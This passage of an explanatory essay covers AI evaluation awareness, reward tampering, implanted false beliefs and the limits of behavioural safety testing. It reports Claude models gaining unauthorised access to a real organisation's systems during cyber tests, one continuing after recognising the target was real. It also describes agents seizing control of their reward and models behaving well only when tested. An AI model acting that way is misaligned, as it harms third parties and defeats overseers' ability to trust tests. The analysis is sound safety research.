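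But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises other work that found small effects. In one study of 25 models, only five showed a gap of more than 1 percentage point in how often they complied with requests, depending on whether they thought anyone was observing them. Another study found that saying "this is a test" made little difference to what a model went on to do.

These results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that claims about safety can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A model may recognise tests well, seldom mention them and behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Removing a thought about tests also disturbs the rest of a model's reasoning, so experiments that do this may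 overstate how much the belief itself affects behaviour.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, while reviewing its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found cases of the opposite mistake, in which models treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

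The six runs involved three models. Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised each time that the system it had reached was real. In two of those runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real did not lead it to stop in any of the four.

Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and reasoned that what it was planning would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof of staging. It never reconsidered, and when real computers elsewhere responded to what it had done, it took them for scripted characters.

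The third, an internal research model, also assumed for most of its run that the systems around it were simulated. Then it noticed that one of them belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 seems to have misjudged its evidence. A model whose training data come from before 2026 should expect to see unfamiliar dates and organisations in real use, so they should hardly have changed the odds. The prompt was much better evidence, since it was usually right. Taking six runs in 141,006 as a rough base rate, a run had about a one in 23,500 chance of reaching someone's real systems. But given the stakes in the database example, evidence only 24 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would have raised that probability to the threshold. Working connections to the outside world, in a test that supposedly had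 none, could easily have been evidence that strong.

Anthropic calls the models' false belief arguably reasonable. It points out that such tests often include realistic details on purpose, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that anything is real. This defence applies to the runs in which the belief lasted, but not to Opus 4.7, which erred in what it did after it had recognised the truth. The newest of the three models was the one that stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

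### Behaving the same way in both cases

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to act the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, and to be careful before concluding that a situation is unreal.

The action threshold gives a simple argument for this norm. If nothing of value depends on what the model does in a test, g is 0 and so is the threshold. Any nonzero probability that the situation is real is then enough to make the model choose whatever would be best if it were. The model doesn't need to work out how large that probability is, because its choice matters only if the situation is real.

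A test usually matters because developers learn from it. If they want to know how the model would behave in real use, a model that behaves worse because it has detected the test misleads them. Then g is negative, and the harmful act is a mistake whether the situation is a test or real.

Following the norm loses something only when an act would be useful in a test but harmful in reality, such as deleting what might be a leftover copy of a database. With the stakes used earlier, a system that follows the norm gives up at most the gain of 1, while one that ignores it can lose 1,000.

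A model that ignored the norm would also have to be very good at spotting tests. Mythos 5 was confident in a verdict that turned out to be wrong. If one in 200 of a model's confident verdicts were wrong, acting on them would lose about 4 per decision on average.

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment in its models rather than give them strict rules, but says that clear rules make most sense when the consequences of errors are severe or a model's own judgment may be unreliable. It adds that firm commitments help when people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. All these reasons apply when a model suspects that its situation isn't real. If it relaxed its standards whenever it believed it was in a simulation, anyone who wanted its help with a crime could tell it that it was in one.

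The norm must allow a model to do some things in a test that would be harmful outside one. Developers need to know whether their models can break into computers, and they can't find out if a model declines every such exercise. Professional security testers handle the same issue by attacking only the systems that the client has agreed to. A model that behaved consistently would do the same in a simulation, and when it discovered a new system, it would ask whether the system was within the agreed limits before asking whether it was real. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the models could look, and the company thinks that clearer limits would probably have prevented the incidents.

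The norm also doesn't protect against a system that doesn't share its developers' aims. Suppose such a system would gain 10 from some forbidden act in real use, but would lose 90 in a test, because its developers would retrain it. Behaving well then serves its aims better whenever it thinks a test is more than 10 per cent likely. If it thinks a test is about 50 per cent likely during safety tests and 1 per cent likely in ordinary use, it will pass every test and commit the act after release. Developers who saw only the test results could not tell it from a system that follows the norm.

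## An AI system's beliefs about how it was trained

An AI system usually can't observe its own training, which is over by the time anyone uses it. Most of what it believes about its training comes from that training. It may be unsure what its developers rewarded it for, or whether they taught it the truth.

### What the reward measured

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward after it acts, and it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Developers use the reward to represent something they care about, such as a finished task. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could never be sure whether it was rewarded for achieving what the developers care about or for producing the signal that reports it.

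Michael Cohen illustrates the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, these numbers are the same, so an agent that starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the box will still have those odds after a million rewards.

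The agent could separate the hypotheses by holding a card in front of the camera. If it receives a reward of 1 when the box shows 0.4 and the card shows 1, the box hypothesis is false. But an agent that wants as much reward as possible then has a reason to keep the card there and to stop anyone from taking it away.

The card reveals which number reaches the agent, but not what the developers wanted, which was presumably a better world. The agent might conclude that they simply wanted to send high rewards, and Cohen and colleagues say no observation can refute this. The developers could explain in plain English what they wanted. But Cohen has seen no convincing way to build an agent that acts on the meaning of such an explanation, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

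The argument rests on six assumptions. An advanced agent must be at least as good as a person at thinking of where its reward might come from. It must plan rationally, which includes valuing information, and must not start out overwhelmingly convinced of the box hypothesis. Testing must have little downside. These four assumptions lead the agent to try the card. The other two make the result catastrophic rather than a nuisance. They are that the agent has some way of gaining lasting control over its reward and that it can defeat the people who try to stop it.

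How convinced the agent must be to skip the test depends on how much reward is at stake. Suppose it expects a million more rewards, averaging 0.6 if it works honestly and 1 if the card trick succeeds, and that it would lose at most 1 by testing the trick. At odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the box, the test gains about 3,960 on average before subtracting that loss. The odds would have to be above about 400,000 to 1 for the test to lose reward on average. With only five rewards left, the average gain at 100 to 1 would be about 0.02, so the agent shouldn't run the test.

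One remedy is to build agents that care only about their next few rewards. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its rewards. The agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens, so power in the outside world is no use to it. But it might suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer, not the number the operator types. It could then trick the operator into having someone alter the computer's memory later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always agreed, so the agent's past rewards cannot show which supposition is correct.

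Evidence can't rule this hypothesis out in advance, so the designers use the prior. They multiply each world-model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, once for every cell of memory it needs to predict events during an episode in the room. If β is 1/2, needing 20 more cells cuts a world-model's weight by a factor of about a million. A world-model in which rewards depend on events outside has to track the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory. The designers prove that they can bring the probability that the agent eventually settles on a harmless world-model as close to 1 as they like by making β small enough.

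The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful world-model needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, the designers report that better-performing agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. Those conditions are very different from a superhuman agent in a sealed room, but the design shows how engineers might deliberately set odds that experience would not settle.

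### Whether agents would care about reward

Cohen accepts that his third assumption fails for some agents. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than "I am rewarded when a certain computer on Earth records a win", so the program would have no reason to test the second hypothesis.

A broader objection, associated with the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, is that reward changes an agent during training without becoming something the agent wants. Fin, one of the podcast's hosts, compares this to breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter. The dogs get better at the task, but none of them learns that anyone is selecting them. Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to find out what counts as success in each. In a new video game, for example, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal, and it could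 then interfere with that observation.

This reply seems good for agents that keep learning their goals from a signal. It is less convincing for a language model whose weights no longer change and which sees no rewards during use, because such a model has no reward signal to experiment on. The model may still be uncertain whether people rewarded its answers for being helpful or for looking helpful. If every answer they rewarded was both, the two accounts describe the same training and lead to the same weights, so the model can't settle the question by examining itself.

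### Implanted beliefs

Developers can also train a model to believe something false. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, one model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if a false claim were true. Developers then train another model on them.

Suppose a model has learned from training documents that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Either bakers use 450°F and the documents reported it, or somebody made the documents up. If the documents are word for word the same in both cases, training on them produces the same weights, and the model can't tell which is true without outside evidence. A model that can search for recipes could still find out. It would have more trouble checking a claim about its own training, because the developers may be the only people who know whether it is true.

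In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models hold such beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each claim. Some claims were plausible news, while others were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they also tried persuasive prompts and a method that edits a model's weights directly.

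Direct editing worked poorly. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led models to use most of the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates several steps removed from the claim. The two methods differed when Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in those trained on documents. The document-trained models also tended to keep their beliefs through a four-turn debate with another model, and often argued back using details from the documents.

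The warning in this experiment was true, and the question that followed was about the false claim itself, so a model that reasoned well about its training should probably have become much less confident.

Training implanted blatant falsehoods less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity often failed to distinguish implanted claims from true ones, but they did distinguish claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

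Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to believe any claim that its developers put in a special field of the prompt. They used synthetic documents about thousands of claims, placing the relevant claim in that field before each document, and then tested the model on claims it had never seen. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the field or the prompt. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, met this standard 9 per cent of the time before this training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

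The model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs instilled by a separate round of training for each claim, especially when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. False claims produced a clear signal in the original model, but in the trained model, false claims in the special field produced a signal much like that of true ones.

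They then rewarded the model for acting on claims without naming their source. This raised the measured rate of belief further, but they warn that training a model on what they were measuring makes the measurement harder to trust.

If implanted and genuine beliefs are equally firm and look the same inside the model, its confidence in a belief is no evidence that the belief is genuine. Suppose developers implanted one in 10,000 of a model's beliefs. The model should then assume a one in 10,000 chance that any particular belief was implanted, however confident it is in that belief. A chance that small hardly matters for beliefs about oven temperatures. But developers have more reason to implant beliefs about the model's own situation, such as the belief that nobody is testing it, so the proportion of implanted beliefs could be much higher in that category.

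### What models can report about themselves

Training can also leave traces. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various named things were real or fictional, and found that training them separately on each false claim made them worse at telling the difference. A model that was unsure whether Hogwarts existed would have some reason to suspect its training.

Models can sometimes describe habits that nobody has described to them. In experiments published in January 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models on economic choices in which the right answer was always the riskier option. The examples never described this as a preference for risk, but the models later described themselves as risk-seeking. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code described its code as insecure. Some models could report that they had a backdoor, a habit that appears only when the prompt contains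 a certain trigger, but they could not normally name the trigger.

A model can sometimes tell by introspection whether its developers trained it to take risks or to avoid them, because the two kinds of training produce different weights, and the weights affect what the model says about itself. It can't learn its developers' reasons this way. Someone may have chosen insecure code as training data for its flaws or collected it carelessly, but the same examples would produce the same habit either way.

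A model might produce such reports by guessing from general knowledge. Felix Binder and colleagues tested for this in 2024 by training models to predict simple features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the records didn't contain. But the method failed on more complex tasks.

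In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection by adding a pattern that represented a known concept to a model's internal activity, then asking the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and very rarely reported one when nothing had been added. A report was therefore strong evidence that a concept had been added. The lack of a report lowered the odds by only about a fifth, because the model failed to report a concept about 80 per cent of the time even when one was present.

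These results show that models have some patchy access to their own dispositions, but not that this access would survive an effort to remove it. Sutradhar and Roger's second round of training made their model less likely to mention where a belief came from, and developers could presumably also train a reckless model to call itself cautious.

### Hypotheses that undermine themselves

It may be unclear how far a model should extend its doubts about its training. Cosmologists have a similar problem with *Boltzmann brains*, brains that form by chance from random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Some theories imply that the universe will last so long that these brains will vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Anyone who accepts such a theory seems to have reason to think she is probably a Boltzmann brain. But if she is one, her memories of telescopes and physics lectures are random,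 so she has no reason to accept the theory.

The physicist Sean Carroll calls beliefs of this kind cognitively unstable and argues that we should reject them. Carlsmith similarly worries that accepting the simulation argument's conclusion removes much of the reason to believe its premises.

The argument shows that a person can't use her evidence to conclude that her evidence is worthless, but it doesn't show that this conclusion is false. A Boltzmann brain could follow the same reasoning and wrongly reassure itself. If the two hypotheses give her present experience the same probability, that experience doesn't change her prior odds between them. So the argument removes a reason to raise the probability that she is a Boltzmann brain, but gives no reason to lower it.

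The most extreme doubt an AI model can have about its training is that everything it learned there is false. It might suspect this because it remembers reading about synthetic document fine-tuning. But if everything it learned is false, so is what it learned about that method, and it loses its reason for suspicion. A model with no true beliefs about the world also couldn't work out which action is better. The model can therefore reasonably set this hypothesis aside when it chooses what to do.

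The argument that universal doubt defeats itself doesn't rule out narrower doubts. Suppose a model considers the hypothesis that its developers implanted a false belief about where it is running, but that the rest of its training was sound. This hypothesis leaves the model's knowledge of fine-tuning methods intact, and that knowledge is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously. Similarly, if a reliable newspaper reports that forgers have been printing fake newspapers, its readers should look more carefully at the next copy. The experiments on implanted beliefs involve narrow falsehoods of this kind, so a model can't use the argument to dismiss the possibility.

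### What behaviour reveals about a model's beliefs

Developers, in turn, have to work out what an AI believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much developers can infer about those beliefs from the AI's behaviour. They assume that the AI chooses whatever is best according to its world-model, and that this world-model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the setting where developers have observed the AI.

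In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, two of which naturally have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for two of the five types and treatment B for three, so the AI prefers B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world-models that match exactly for the original patients but differ for the new ones.

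| | Original patients: A | Original patients: B | With the second drug: A | With the second drug: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world-model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Second world-model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

An AI with the first world-model would keep choosing B, while one with the second would switch to A. The doctors couldn't determine which AI they had from any amount of data on the original patients. The data do narrow the possible range of B's advantage over A with the second drug, measured as a difference in the share of patients helped, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. But since the narrower range still includes both positive and negative values, the doctors can't rule out either choice.

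Bellot and colleagues' first theorem states when they could. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 original patients already had good blood pressure, and that B worked for 80 of those 90 and A for 30. The second drug makes no difference to these 90, so B will help at least 80 patients in 100 and A at most 40, whatever the AI believes about the other ten. The AI will therefore choose B. Behaviour is a good guide only when the new setting resembles situations that were common in the old one.

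Developers could also ask the AI what it believes, but then they need it to answer honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that reports its beliefs with one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true. To adapt the paper's weather example, suppose the evaluators check answers about the wind against an instrument that works throughout training. During training, the two agents give the same answers and receive the same feedback. If the instrument later jams at "no wind", the honest agent may infer from other measurements that it is windy and say so, while the other agent says there is no wind. The truth here corresponds to the number on the box in the earlier example, and the evaluators' judgment corresponds to the number the camera records.

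Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't imply that a dishonest agent is likely. Training might favour honesty, for example, because honesty is simpler. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

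Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, similarly concludes that safety tests can't separate a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it notices a test. To show that the second kind can exist, he made one from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, using ordinary fine-tuning. It complied perfectly when the prompt clearly indicated a test, but not when the prompt only implied one. Because he built this model on purpose, it provides little evidence about how often such models arise by accident.

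Bad results are more informative than good ones, because one clear violation rules out the hypothesis that a model always complies, while a model that sometimes fails to comply could still pass a thousand tests.

### When a developer's word is evidence

Developers could tell a model how they trained it and whether its situation is real. How much the model should learn from such a statement depends on how often they would make it if it were false. Suppose they always say "this is real" when it is, and also say so in one test out of 100. The statement is 100 times as probable if the situation is real as if it is a test, so a model that thought the two equally likely should now be about 99 per cent confident that the situation is real. If the developers say it in every test too, the statement is equally probable either way and the model learns nothing from it.

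Honest mistakes make a developer's statements less reliable, just as lies do. The false statement about internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was an honest mistake, but it misled a model that relied on it as much as a lie would have.

Researchers who want a model to believe false statements must consider the same likelihood ratio. Sutradhar and Roger included some true claims in their training data so that a claim's appearance in the special field would not be evidence that it was false. Conversely, each false statement that developers make in a prompt gives a well-informed model a reason to discount their true statements.

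A developer could reserve one channel for statements that are always true, and the model could check some of them, such as a claim about which tools are connected. But a perfect record on checkable statements is equally consistent with the hypothesis that the developer is always honest and the hypothesis that it is honest only when the model can check. The model often can't check the statements it most needs to trust, which are about its training and whether a situation is real. To judge those, it would need other evidence about the developer, such as outside audits or a known penalty for being caught in a lie. It would also need a reason to think its beliefs about the audits were not implanted.
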